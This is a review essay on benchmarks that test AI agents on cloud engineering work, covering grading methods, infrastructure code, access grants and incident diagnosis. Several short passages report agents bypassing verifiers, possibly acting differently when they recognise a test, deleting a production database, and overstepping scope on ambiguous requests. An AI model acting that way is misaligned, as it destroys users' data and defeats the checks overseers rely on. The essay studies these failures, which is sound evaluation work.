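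Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *SREGym* that grading against fixed labels often marked correct diagnoses as wrong because the labels were ambiguous or overlapped. They use a language model as the judge instead. It receives the true cause, the agent's diagnosis and nine yes-or-no questions in three equally weighted groups. The groups cover whether the agent found the component where the trouble began, whether it gave the concrete details, such as which port number was wrong, and whether it correctly described the extent of the failure. A diagnosis needs at least 7/9 to pass, so an agent that misses a whole group fails because it can score no more than 6/9.

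To test the judge, a human expert graded 100 diagnoses independently. The default judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the expert on 95 of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Sonnet's kappa was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, agreed with the expert on 85 and 88 diagnoses, and with each other on 97. Clark and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that the checklist matters more than the choice of model.

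Because only two verdicts are possible, those three totals can occur together only if GPT-5.4 also disagreed with the expert in all 12 cases where Kimi did. Models can therefore agree because they make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human check. Changing the judge from Sonnet to GPT-5.4 would also raise the number of disputed verdicts from 5 to 15 in 100.

Clark and colleagues grade repairs with programs that check whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem of judging text by grading only the repair. A fixed check is the better choice where it can measure the outcome directly. Judges are most useful for explanations, because a correct one can be worded in many ways.

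### Testing the test

Before using each task, Fu and colleagues check that a repair they know to be correct passes and that making no repair fails.

If the correct repair fails the test, the task may be impossible or the verifier too strict, and agents would lose points unfairly. If doing nothing passes, agents get credit without fixing anything. This can easily happen on Kubernetes, which restarts failed containers automatically, so an injected crash may disappear before the agent runs a command.

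Fu and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks and credit only their own with both runs. They mark a benchmark down if its documentation doesn't mention the runs, so some of the other developers may have done them without reporting them.

These two runs can miss many grading errors because most attempts are neither perfect nor idle. An alert check that passed the correct repair and failed the idle run would still accept ITBench's email repair. Fu and colleagues therefore also have agents search each task for shortcuts, and fix the weaknesses the agents find. Detection tests also need healthy systems, because otherwise an agent that always reports a fault would get a perfect score. ORCA-bench, one of the replayed tests in their comparison, includes 195 cases with no fault alongside 884 incident tasks.

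### Mean score, pass rate and best-of-N

Let $s_1,\dots,s_N$ be the scores from $N$ attempts at one task, where a score of 1 means that the attempt met every requirement. Three common ways to summarise them are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j,\qquad \text{pass rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_j=1],\qquad \text{best-of-}N=\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j s_j=1\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A benchmark averages the result over all its tasks to get the pass rate, which papers often call Pass@1.

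Suppose an agent makes three attempts at a task with five equally weighted requirements. It meets all five in each of the first two attempts and three in the last, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0.6. The mean score is $2.6/3\approx0.87$, the pass rate is $2/3\approx67\%$, and the best-of-three score is 100%.

For unattended work, the pass rate matters most. The mean counts the third attempt as 0.6 of a success, even if one of the requirements it missed was keeping the customer's data. Best-of-three assumes that the agent can start each attempt from a fresh copy of the broken system and that someone can tell which attempt worked. In a real incident, a failed first attempt may leave the system worse for the second. Best-of-N is more relevant when the agent can fully undo its changes and reliably check whether they worked.

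Jha and colleagues use a general formula for the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, estimated from $n$ runs of which $c$ succeeded:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

When $k=1$, this is the share of runs that succeeded, $c/n$. GPT-4o repaired one ITBench scenario in six of ten runs, a pass rate of 60%. From the same runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 97%. The estimated chance that all three succeed, which is the figure a company needs if it faces the same fault three times, is only 17%.

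The choice of measure can make published results hard to compare. *AOI* (2026), which describes a system that learns from failed attempts, reports a headline score of 66.3% on 86 AIOpsLab tasks. This is a best-of-five score, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The average pass rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 13%, if the system solved each of those tasks only once, to 66.3%, if it solved them every time.

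### Leaks, shortcuts and small samples

A model may have seen a task or its answer during training. The AIOpsLab paper prints the code for the network-port problem, including the answer, so a model trained on the paper could name the right service without investigating. Jha and colleagues published 11 of their first 94 scenarios and kept the other 83 for scoring. This protects the answers but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tests. Another defence is to reuse a fault across different services and types of task. Chen and colleagues calculate that a fault that works on all 28 services of their social-media application yields 112 problems when combined with four types of task. An agent can't memorise one answer for all of them, but they are much less varied than 112 different faults would be.

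Agents may also look for the grader and try to satisfy it without doing the work. Fu and colleagues cite a coding benchmark in which 10.2% of attempts bypassed the verifier. They keep their own verifier and its data out of the agent's reach and treat missing evidence as a failure. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently in one. Fu and colleagues write plain instructions with no obvious signs of an evaluation, but a system full of simulated customers may still look artificial.

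Small task sets make scores imprecise. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. Each task is worth more than eight percentage points, and the top configuration probably owes some of its lead to luck. Gao and colleagues plan to expand the set to 40 to 60 tasks.

Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty in a score more than repeating the same tasks does. ITBench's repair rate of 11.4% has a standard error of 1.5 points, roughly what you get by treating all 420 runs as independent. But ten runs of one incident are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a different incident, so the true uncertainty is larger. Fu and colleagues account for this by resampling whole tasks to calculate their error bars. With 20 tasks and an agent that always solves the same half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way.

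The choice of tasks also affects how hard a benchmark is. Jha and colleagues studied 105 real incidents from their own online products but left out some patterns that were too complex to reproduce, which may have made ITBench easier than real work. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that target weaknesses in leading models, which probably made their benchmark harder. A 60% pass rate on either benchmark doesn't mean an agent could handle 60% of a company's incidents.

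## Setting up, configuring and granting access

Most of an entry-level cloud engineer's work is planned work, in which somebody asks for a machine, a pipeline or a permission and the engineer provides it. The examples in Manifold's cloud question are all of this kind. Leading models now write infrastructure code that passes Terraform's basic checks about four times in five. They do much worse when the code must also be secure or when the request is vague. Good tests of agents granting access are hard to find.

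### One request, from message to working machine

Suppose someone at the clinic-booking company writes to an agent, "Give the data team a GPU machine with read access to this storage." A GPU is a processor well suited to machine learning. The storage is a bucket (a named container for files) that holds exported appointment data.

The agent first has to work out what the request means, because the message leaves out which GPU the team needs, for how long, and who is on the team. The account may also have two similarly named buckets, one with the patients' names removed and one with them left in. If the agent picks the wrong one, the machine still starts and the team still finds files to read, so nobody gets an error showing that the team can now see private data.

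Next, the agent writes the Terraform files. It chooses a machine type, an image with the right GPU driver, a network, rules for who can connect, and a role that lets programs on the machine read the bucket. Several of these choices can be wrong without causing an error. A machine without the driver still starts, but many machine-learning programs will run slowly on its ordinary processor. The team can still connect if the login port is open to the whole internet instead of only the office network. If the machine costs $4 an hour and has no shutdown time, the company pays about $2,900 a month even if nobody uses it.

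The agent has done its job if the role allows exactly the actions the team needs, in this case listing and reading the files in one bucket. If the role lacks one of these, the team will soon complain. If it also allows something extra, such as deleting files, the team may never notice, because everything the team tries will work.

A proper check therefore includes actions that should fail. The agent logs in as a team member, runs a small calculation on the GPU and reads a file. It then tries to save a test file to the bucket, open the other bucket, and connect from outside the office. AWS should block all three. The request is complete only when these checks pass and a shutdown time is in place.

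*GUIOpsBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real ticket that shows why the last step matters. An engineer at a large cloud provider created a machine for a new order-lookup service and placed it behind a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines. The monitoring page showed the machine as unhealthy because a firewall rule blocked the port for health checks. The engineer opened the port, waited for the indicator to turn green and closed the ticket. The job took about 15 minutes and involved five console pages. If an agent had stopped after creating the machine, the service could not have used it.

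### Writing infrastructure code

IaC-Eval (2024) is the best-known test of this skill. GPT-4 solved 19% of its Terraform tasks, compared with 87% of a standard set of Python problems. When *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reran the benchmark's reference solutions, only 59% passed Terraform's planning step. Some may have stopped working because Terraform and AWS had changed, but the early scores are hard to interpret either way.

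*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) repaired and updated 186 of the tasks. The code must pass three checks in order. First, Terraform's "validate" command looks for syntax errors and settings that don't exist. The "plan" command then exposes missing pieces. Finally, a policy program tests whether the plan contains what was requested. GPT-5.4 passed all three checks on 62.4% of tasks at the first attempt. Of its 70 failures, 28 came at validation, 14 at planning and 28 at the policy check.

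The much older GPT-4o passed 41.4% on its own. With a tool for looking up documentation it passed 70.4%, and with up to three further attempts after seeing the error messages it passed 84.4%. An agent that can look things up and retry is closer to how companies would use these models, so GPT-5.4's single-attempt result probably understates what it could do in a good harness.

Jouini then showed GPT-4o the text of the policy program, which raised the score to 93.0% and cut policy failures from 14 to 3. So most of those 14 failures came from requirements that the request hadn't made clear, not from an inability to write the code. A company has the same problem if only a senior engineer knows its rule about approved machine types.

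Writing infrastructure code from scratch is also easier than changing a company's existing code. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 changes to make to existing AWS projects averaging ten files each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34%, although its code passed 53% of the individual tests. That model dates from early 2025, so the result is a baseline for later models but weak evidence of what current ones can do.

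None of these tests creates anything in a cloud account. A deployment can fail even after its plan succeeds, for instance because the provider has no GPU machines left in that region. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) measured deployment on 153 scenarios. With up to 25 rounds of feedback, the best models produced a deployable template 98% of the time, but only 25.2% matched what the user wanted, and 8.4% passed a security check. Error messages helped the models fix templates that failed to deploy, but a template that deploys and doesn't do what the user wanted produces no error message.

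### Valid code with weak security

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, studied the security problem using newer models. They asked the models for storage, encryption keys and private networks in 17 scenarios, then checked the results with two scanners, which are programs that compare a configuration with a list of known risks. Checkov is the stricter scanner, and they set Trivy to ignore minor findings. Each request came in three versions: one that didn't mention security, one with general security advice, and one that named the specific rules the scanners would apply.

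When the request didn't mention security, no configuration from the three leading models passed Checkov, and only 11 in total passed Trivy. The table gives the results when the request listed the rules, and its security columns cover only code that had passed validation.

| Model | Code that validates, all requests | Passes Trivy | Passes Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (called Opus 4 in the paper) | 80.4% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
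| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |

The Checkov column makes the results look worse than they are, because two of the most common failures were storage buckets that don't send event notifications and buckets that aren't copied to another region. The data team's bucket may need neither, and a second copy would add to the bill. Trivy is probably the better guide to serious mistakes, and the models' Trivy results differ a great deal. GPT-5.4 did worse with the detailed rules than with general advice because it attempted more elaborate designs and connected their parts incorrectly.

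Scanners can also help a model fix its code. After GPT-5.4 revised its code once using the scanners' output, its Trivy pass rate rose from 17.7% to 61.4% across all versions of the request. Vargas and colleagues conclude that companies should always scan generated code, which seems right. But a scanner can't detect that the agent gave the data team the wrong bucket, because both buckets may be configured correctly.

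### Granting access

Unnoticed mistakes can do the most harm in permissions, and there is little evidence on how well models set them. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which models wrote AWS access policies from plain descriptions. The policies tended to allow too much. Many were also "incomparable" with the correct policy, which in the notation above means that $G$ included actions outside $R$ but lacked some actions in $R$. The main cause was imprecise requests.

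*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) tests how well a rater can judge the risk of a change to cloud access. Its 534 cases cover 13 kinds of change, such as attaching a policy to a role, opening a storage bucket, or removing a cap on what a role can do. A good rater could review an agent's grants, but the test doesn't show whether an agent would make the right grants itself.

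Rootly AI Labs' *SRE-skills-bench* consists mostly of multiple-choice questions. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, lists 245 questions on AWS permissions and 69 on storage security, along with larger sets on Azure and Google Cloud. The results are useful for someone choosing between two models. In Rootly's tests, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 8% on the permissions questions and by 13% on storage security.

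It is much weaker evidence about whether either model could handle the data team's request. A multiple-choice question contains the relevant facts and the right answer, but in a real account the agent has to discover that there are two buckets, notice that an existing role already covers half of what is needed, write the policy, apply it and test it. A model can also answer a question about least privilege correctly and then grant far too much access when a narrow policy keeps producing errors.

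Rootly AI Labs separately tests whether models can write Terraform code that runs. Almost all of the models produced code, but the best, DeepSeek Chat, passed only 27% of the test, and many attempts failed before Terraform finished setting up. Those models are old, so the figure can't be compared directly with the newer quiz results, but it does show that writing plausible code is a different skill from writing code that runs.

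None of these studies directly tests whether an agent grants the right permissions, though such a test would be simple to design. The agent would grant a role in a disposable account, and a program would then try a list of allowed and forbidden actions.

### Builds, pipelines and monitoring

Before a team can deploy software, it has to compile the code and gather the right versions of everything the code depends on, a step called building. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this as one of four stages, using more than 700 tasks from Java and Go projects. Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had the best result at every stage, though it tied with another harness on fixing bugs.

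| Stage | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or set up the build | 54 | 51.9% |
| Detect a problem in a running program | 34 | 20.6% |
| Fix a bug in the code | 310 | 23.9% |
| Write a test that catches the bug | 310 | 13.9% |
| All four in sequence | 18 | 0% |

In the build stage, agents were worst at moving a project from one build tool to another and at preparing releases for particular uses. Tang and colleagues attribute 37% of the build failures to missing specialist knowledge and 23% to poor planning, where an agent might fix the first error and then lose track of the others. The build tasks are a reasonable stand-in for assembling the software on a machine image, where versions also have to match. But none of the stages involves building a machine image or running a deployment pipeline, the automated sequence that tests new code and releases it.

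In the monitoring task, the agent watches a running program through standard command-line tools and names what is wrong, such as a memory leak. The result is even worse than it looks, because the instructions list five possible problems and random guessing would score about 20% if each were equally common. In 37% of the failures, the agent took a single reading when it needed a series. A single reading of 3 GB can't reveal a memory leak, because a leak is a rise in memory use over time.

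Most companies store such readings in a database, so an agent can query the past six hours instead of monitoring them live. Grafana's *Introducing o11y-bench* (2026) tests agents on this kind of stored data. Grafana makes widely used software for displaying monitoring data, and the benchmark's 63 tasks run on a real copy of that software filled with artificial data. One task asks which service had the largest backlog of retried payments and whether the next-worst service had a comparable problem.

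The verifier catches answers that sound right but are wrong. If an agent reports a response time of 2.3 seconds, the verifier runs its own query on the same data to check the number. If the agent says it has repaired a dashboard, the verifier opens the saved dashboard and runs the query inside it.

Grafana tested 29 model variants three times on each task, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. The models scored close to the maximum on tasks that use Grafana's API and did fairly well on queries about metrics. Logs and traces were harder, and editing dashboards was hardest, because a dashboard can load normally while one of its panels shows the wrong data. Many models solved a task at least once in three attempts, but far fewer solved it every time.

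The headline score is ambiguous, however, because Grafana defines it in one place as the average score over three runs and in another as getting a task right all three times. The agent in the earlier example, which scored 1, 1 and 0.6, would get 0.87 under the first definition and 0 under the second. The ranking is therefore more useful than the scores.

### When the request is vague

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at the software company PocketOS that reportedly deleted the production database and its backups while working on a task in a test environment. They argue that such accidents often begin with an ordinary instruction that leaves out which object the user means or how far the agent may go.

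To measure this, they built 69 tasks around documented incidents and known tool behaviour, such as deleting an old code branch, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They then varied only the wording of the request, in three ways:

- how clearly it states the action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object, from a full name to "the old one" (four levels)
- whether the action affects a contained test system or a shared production one (two levels)

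Each task has 32 versions, which makes 2,208 requests in all. The system and the correct action stay the same throughout. The agents ran in containers without human approval. Some tools were real, while others, including the Kubernetes command line, were imitations.

A program compared the system's state before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had changed an object other than the intended one. It recorded excess scope if the agent had done more than the task required, even on the right object, for example by using a broader or more destructive command. A run could receive both labels. A run counted as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else.

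In Ji and colleagues' study, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The abstract wrongly gives the higher range as a share of all runs, and Fu and colleagues repeat the mistake.

| Configuration | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either violation | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode + Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
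| Claude Code + Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode + Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex + Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode + DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked a question. When they acted, DeepSeek-v4 and Haiku in Claude Code each overstepped about 56% of the time.

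Naming the exact object in the request helped most. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the request named the exact object, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. In 75.1% of the latter runs, agents changed the wrong object. Making the action clearer had a smaller effect. Mentioning that the system was a shared production one barely changed how often agents acted, which was in 64.0% of runs, compared with 65.5% on contained systems.

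How often agents exceeded their scope also varied by type of task. They did so in 77.2% of runs when the task involved infrastructure, capacity or monitoring, in 59.8% when they had to deploy software or control traffic, and in only 16.0% when they worked on releases and pipelines. Changing a shared traffic rule can affect every service that uses it, whereas deleting a branch affects only that branch.

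Ji and colleagues recommend a harness with a built-in way for the agent to ask the user questions, but their evidence that this prevents violations is weak. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it overstepped just as much and completed tasks safely less often. The results may understate the value of asking, because Ji and colleagues scored each run by where the agent stopped, and in a real company a colleague could have answered. They also propose training models to hold back, requiring confirmation for destructive commands, and blocking some commands at the operating-system level, but they tested none of these.

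These rates don't predict how often agents would go wrong at work, because only one version in 32 is fully explicit and Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are small models. But "this storage" is the kind of phrase that caused trouble, so the sensible response to the data team's message is to give the bucket's full name and ask whether it is the right one.

### Tests on real accounts

The best evidence from real provider accounts comes from agents that click through web consoles, which is how much of the work is done in at least some places. Huang and colleagues found that staff at one large cloud provider completed 89% of routine tickets over two months entirely in the console. That share would be much lower at a small company that manages everything in Terraform.

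One study gave seven models written procedures to carry out on the live consoles of AWS, Google Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcengine, then checked the state of the account. Working only from screenshots, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 13.7% of tasks. It completed 50.1% with a harness that numbered the buttons, which let it pick one by number instead of giving coordinates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 2.4% to 48.9%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in hitting the right button, a problem that an agent on a command line doesn't have. The study also left out the most expensive models because they were slow, so 50.1% is not the limit of what was possible at the time.

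*AliyunConsoleAgent* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores at Alibaba Cloud. Its agents follow the company's published instructions in real test accounts to check whether the instructions still work. Where possible, the grader uses the provider's audit log, which records what happened in the account. On 278 difficult tasks, the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded 65.3% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the job reached 63.5% at 92% lower cost.

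On tasks with Alibaba's virtual machines, the agent's success rate rose from 34% in empty accounts to 84% when software first created the resources the instructions required, such as an existing machine to modify. Alibaba has also used an earlier version of the system to check more than 54,000 procedures, and it found 4,399 errors that product teams accepted as valid. This is real operational work at scale, although mistakes in a test account do little harm and the agent always has instructions to follow.

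The evidence for the other everyday tasks is weaker, and for some of them there is none from a real account.

| Task | Closest test | Evidence from a real provider account |
|---|---|---|
| Create and change machines and storage | Live web consoles | Good, when the agent has written instructions |
| Write infrastructure code | Plans, policy checks and scanners | Little; most tests stop before deployment |
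| Build a machine image | Building Java and Go software | None |
| Change a deployment pipeline | Release tasks in containers | None |
| Assign permissions | Multiple-choice questions and risk ratings | None |
| Query monitoring data | Real Grafana software with artificial data | None |

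## Finding the cause of a failure

An incident starts with a symptom, and someone has to find the fault behind it. In tests on recorded incidents, the best agents name the correct cause between 10% and 86% of the time, depending on how much information they start with, how hard the faults are and how strictly the testers grade. Agents often give the right answer without checking it.

### Working backwards from a symptom

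As in the payment example, a fault in one service spreads to the services that depend on it, and the most prominent alert often comes from the service closest to the customers. The agent has to follow the dependencies back to the original fault, using four main kinds of evidence. Metrics show when behaviour changed, traces show which call is slow or failing, logs may contain an error message, and the change history shows what people changed shortly before the problem began.

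Suppose the clinic-booking company gets three alerts at 10:02. The loudest reports that 35% of website requests are failing. The others report slow logins and timeouts in the appointments service. An agent that looked only at the loudest alert might start more copies of the website, which wouldn't help.

A trace of one failed request shows that the website passed it on immediately and that the appointments service then waited five seconds for the database. Logins are waiting for the same database. Its processor is nearly idle, but "too many connections" appears repeatedly in its log, and its metrics show open connections rising from 40 at 9:55 to the limit of 100 at 10:01. The agent lists the connections by owner and finds that 65 belong to the program that sends appointment reminders, up from 5. A colleague released a new version of that program at 9:54. Its code opens a connection for every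 reminder and never closes it.

The reminder program caused no alert because it was getting every connection it requested. The timing of the release is only weak evidence that it caused the failure, since someone might also have changed a firewall rule at 9:54. The diagnosis is convincing because the agent has separate evidence for each step: the code leaks connections, the leaked connections fill the database, and the other services fail because they can't get one.

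### How wrong suspects affect the score

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 recorded Kubernetes incidents, 40 of them public and 19 held back. The agent has up to 100 turns to search the saved data and must then list the smallest set of Kubernetes objects that independently caused the incident. In one public task, customers can't use a shop's front end because a network policy blocks all its ports.

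An agent that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. Otherwise, its score is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true causes listed}}{\text{true causes listed}+\text{wrong suspects listed}}.$$

Naming only the network policy scores 1, and adding one wrong suspect reduces the score to 0.5. The headline score averages three attempts at every task. An agent could therefore score 50% by getting half the incidents exactly right and failing the rest. If every incident had a single cause, an agent could also score 50% by always naming the cause and one wrong suspect. The second agent would be more useful to an engineer who can check two suspects quickly.

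At the launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. By late November, Artificial Analysis's leaderboard had GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. With only 59 incidents, each score probably has a margin of error of around ten points, so the scores don't reliably rank the top three. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns, 12.9 on average, but did not make the top three.

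Agents score much higher under a more lenient grading rule. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, graded agents on ITBench incidents by recall, the share of true causes that appear anywhere in the agent's list. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 75.5%, three months before the best model scored 47% on ITBench-AA. The two tests also used different harnesses, but much of the gap is probably because recall doesn't penalize wrong causes in the list.

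An agent that investigates too much can blame the wrong things. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task on ITBench-AA, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored only 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that investigate for a long time tend to add to their list of causes symptoms that appeared at the same time, or the controller of the software that injected the fault. The penalty for naming that controller is debatable, because an agent that does so has traced the cause further back than the graders wanted, and most real incidents involve no such software. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that a given model would do better if it stopped sooner. Sebin and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less often in its failed runs, which suggests that it sometimes stops too early.

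### Right answers without the evidence

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) grade an agent's investigation as well as its answer. They injected 57 types of fault into two demonstration applications on a real Kubernetes cluster: a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41. After confirming that each fault had taken effect, they ran twelve diagnostic tools on the broken system and saved the output. This produced 754 cases in which every agent faces the same incident but chooses its own diagnostic queries. The agent must pick the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of allowed answers.

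For each case, Wang and colleagues also specify the facts that an agent needs to see to justify its answer. In one shop case, a service sends traffic to programs with a particular label, but the running programs lack that label. The agent should find that the service has no programs behind it ($M_1$), the label it looks for ($M_2$) and the labels the programs actually have ($M_3$). A configuration file shows both sets of labels together ($M_4$). The evidence is complete if

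$$M_1 \land \left[M_4 \lor (M_2 \land M_3)\right],$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". An agent that finds $M_1$ and $M_2$ can guess that the labels don't match, but it hasn't seen the mismatch.

| Model | Shop: correct cause | Shop: complete evidence | Train site: correct cause | Train site: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
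| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 25% | 39% |

These are six of the eleven models in the study, including the best on each application. GPT-5 named the right cause without complete evidence in 33.1% of shop cases and 29.4% of train-site cases. The much smaller Qwen3-14B more often collected all the necessary evidence but gave the wrong answer, as it did in 21.7% of shop cases.

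Wang and colleagues read 100 of the investigations that had reached the right answer with incomplete evidence, to check whether the agents had scored low on evidence only because they took valid routes the graders hadn't thought of. The agent had established the cause in another way in only 5% of them. In 73%, it had stopped at a telling error message or event without tracing its source, and in 22% it had guessed between explanations that the evidence didn't rule out.

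An experienced engineer may also guess correctly from a familiar error, but the skipped check is often needed for the repair. In one train-site case, the agent correctly reported that the login service was using the wrong database port, 34001, but never looked up the right one, 3306. In a shop case, it correctly blamed a delay in the product catalogue's code without opening the code, which contained an explicit three-second pause. Such guesses are easier with a list of allowed answers, which engineers don't have in a real incident.

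The problem also occurs outside this test. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyzed 5,000 investigations by ten agent configurations and found that agents often identify the faulty component without working out how the fault spread from one service to the next.

### Reading the charts

Engineers spend much of an incident looking at charts to work out which change came first and which changes are related. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill separately. Researchers mainly from Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and Carnegie Mellon University built it from 142 sets of measurements from 63 real incidents at Datadog. They used the engineers' chat messages from those incidents to help write 750 multiple-choice questions. Some questions ask whether anything on a chart is abnormal, or when the problem began. The hardest ask whether unusual behaviour on two charts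 is related and which chart changed first.

GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.7% for two Datadog researchers who specialise in monitoring data and 69.7% for two researchers without that specialism. Always choosing the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 45.1%.

The gap is smaller on the 188 questions that the specialists answered, a random quarter of the test. GPT-5 got 58 of them wrong, for a score of about 69%. One clear weakness was picking out the abnormal line on a crowded chart. GPT-5 did this correctly 32% of the time, compared with 78% for the specialists, although the specialists saw only a few questions of this type.

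People and models also made different mistakes. At least one specialist was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 was right on 11 of the 23 that both specialists missed. Xie and colleagues calculate that a perfect judge choosing between a model's answer and a specialist's would get 87.2% of the questions right. No company has a perfect judge, so this is an upper limit.

Newer models had not clearly improved on ARFBench by spring 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 61.3%, and an experimental Datadog model built for this kind of data scored 63.9%. Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* listed no later models in April, so its results are a poor guide to the agents available at the end of the year.

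### Starting from a vague report

Customers who report a problem rarely know which service has failed. *ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) varies how much the agent is told at the start, from a precise description of the failing service to "users are reporting site issues". The test application is a shop with 19 services written in 13 programming languages. It ran for six days and produced more than 50 GB of monitoring data. Agents can read the source code and search the monitoring data with the same tools that engineers use. Some faults overlap, and some go unnoticed for hours. Some of the 1,079 tasks contain no fault.

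Gong and colleagues tested five leading models. At medium difficulty, the best model found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. With only vague reports, the best result was 10%. Removing the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of incidents. During a real outage, such an error could send engineers to the wrong service.

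Part of the team works at Traversal, which sells an agent for diagnosing incidents, so it benefits if general models look inadequate. Gong and colleagues argue that real performance is probably even lower, because company systems are larger and change constantly. They also note that agents start the test with no knowledge of the organisation or its past incidents. That could make the test harder than real work, since a company can give its agent old incident reports.

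But such reports don't always help. Wang and colleagues gave three models records of successful investigations that began with similar symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the shop but fell from 58% to 56% on the train site. The same symptom can have different causes, so an old investigation may lead the agent to the wrong one.

### Why agents blame the wrong thing

Some of the lowest scores come from OpenRCA, a benchmark that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built from 335 real failures in telecom, banking and online-market systems. In a typical task, the agent is told that something failed between 9:00 and 9:30 on a given day and must find which component failed and why. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran five models on every case. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a fully correct answer in only 12.5% of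 cases.

They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for twelve kinds of mistake in the 1,675 runs, and verified its classifications themselves. These four concern the agents' reasoning:

| Mistake | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gave the data a meaning that the values didn't support | 71.2% |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
| Never checked the finding against another source | 18.6% |

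Agents often mistake a symptom for the cause because it appeared at the same time as the failure. In the booking example, the appointments service slowed down just as the website began to fail, so an agent might blame that service and stop. The service did contribute to the failure, but the agent would have missed the underlying cause, which was the reminder program.

Better instructions did little to fix these mistakes. When Kim and colleagues required Claude Sonnet 4 to form a hypothesis about each type of measurement, it examined more data but misread it about as often. When they described the common mistakes to the model, it acknowledged the warnings but still made the same mistakes.

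Changing the harness helped somewhat more. OpenRCA's standard agent has one part that plans the investigation and another that writes and runs code, and each sees only a summary of the other's work. Kim and colleagues let the two parts share code, error messages and reasoning. Communication mistakes fell by about 14 to 15 percentage points for the two models that improved most. The effect on answers was small. In the banking test, where each case was worth about 2.4 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one fully correct diagnosis to three.

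Kim and colleagues attribute the most common mistakes to the agent's design because all five models made them. That doesn't follow, since models of the same generation can share weaknesses. *Beyond Fault Localization* offers better evidence for their view. It found that different models in the same harness made more similar mistakes than the same model did in different harnesses.

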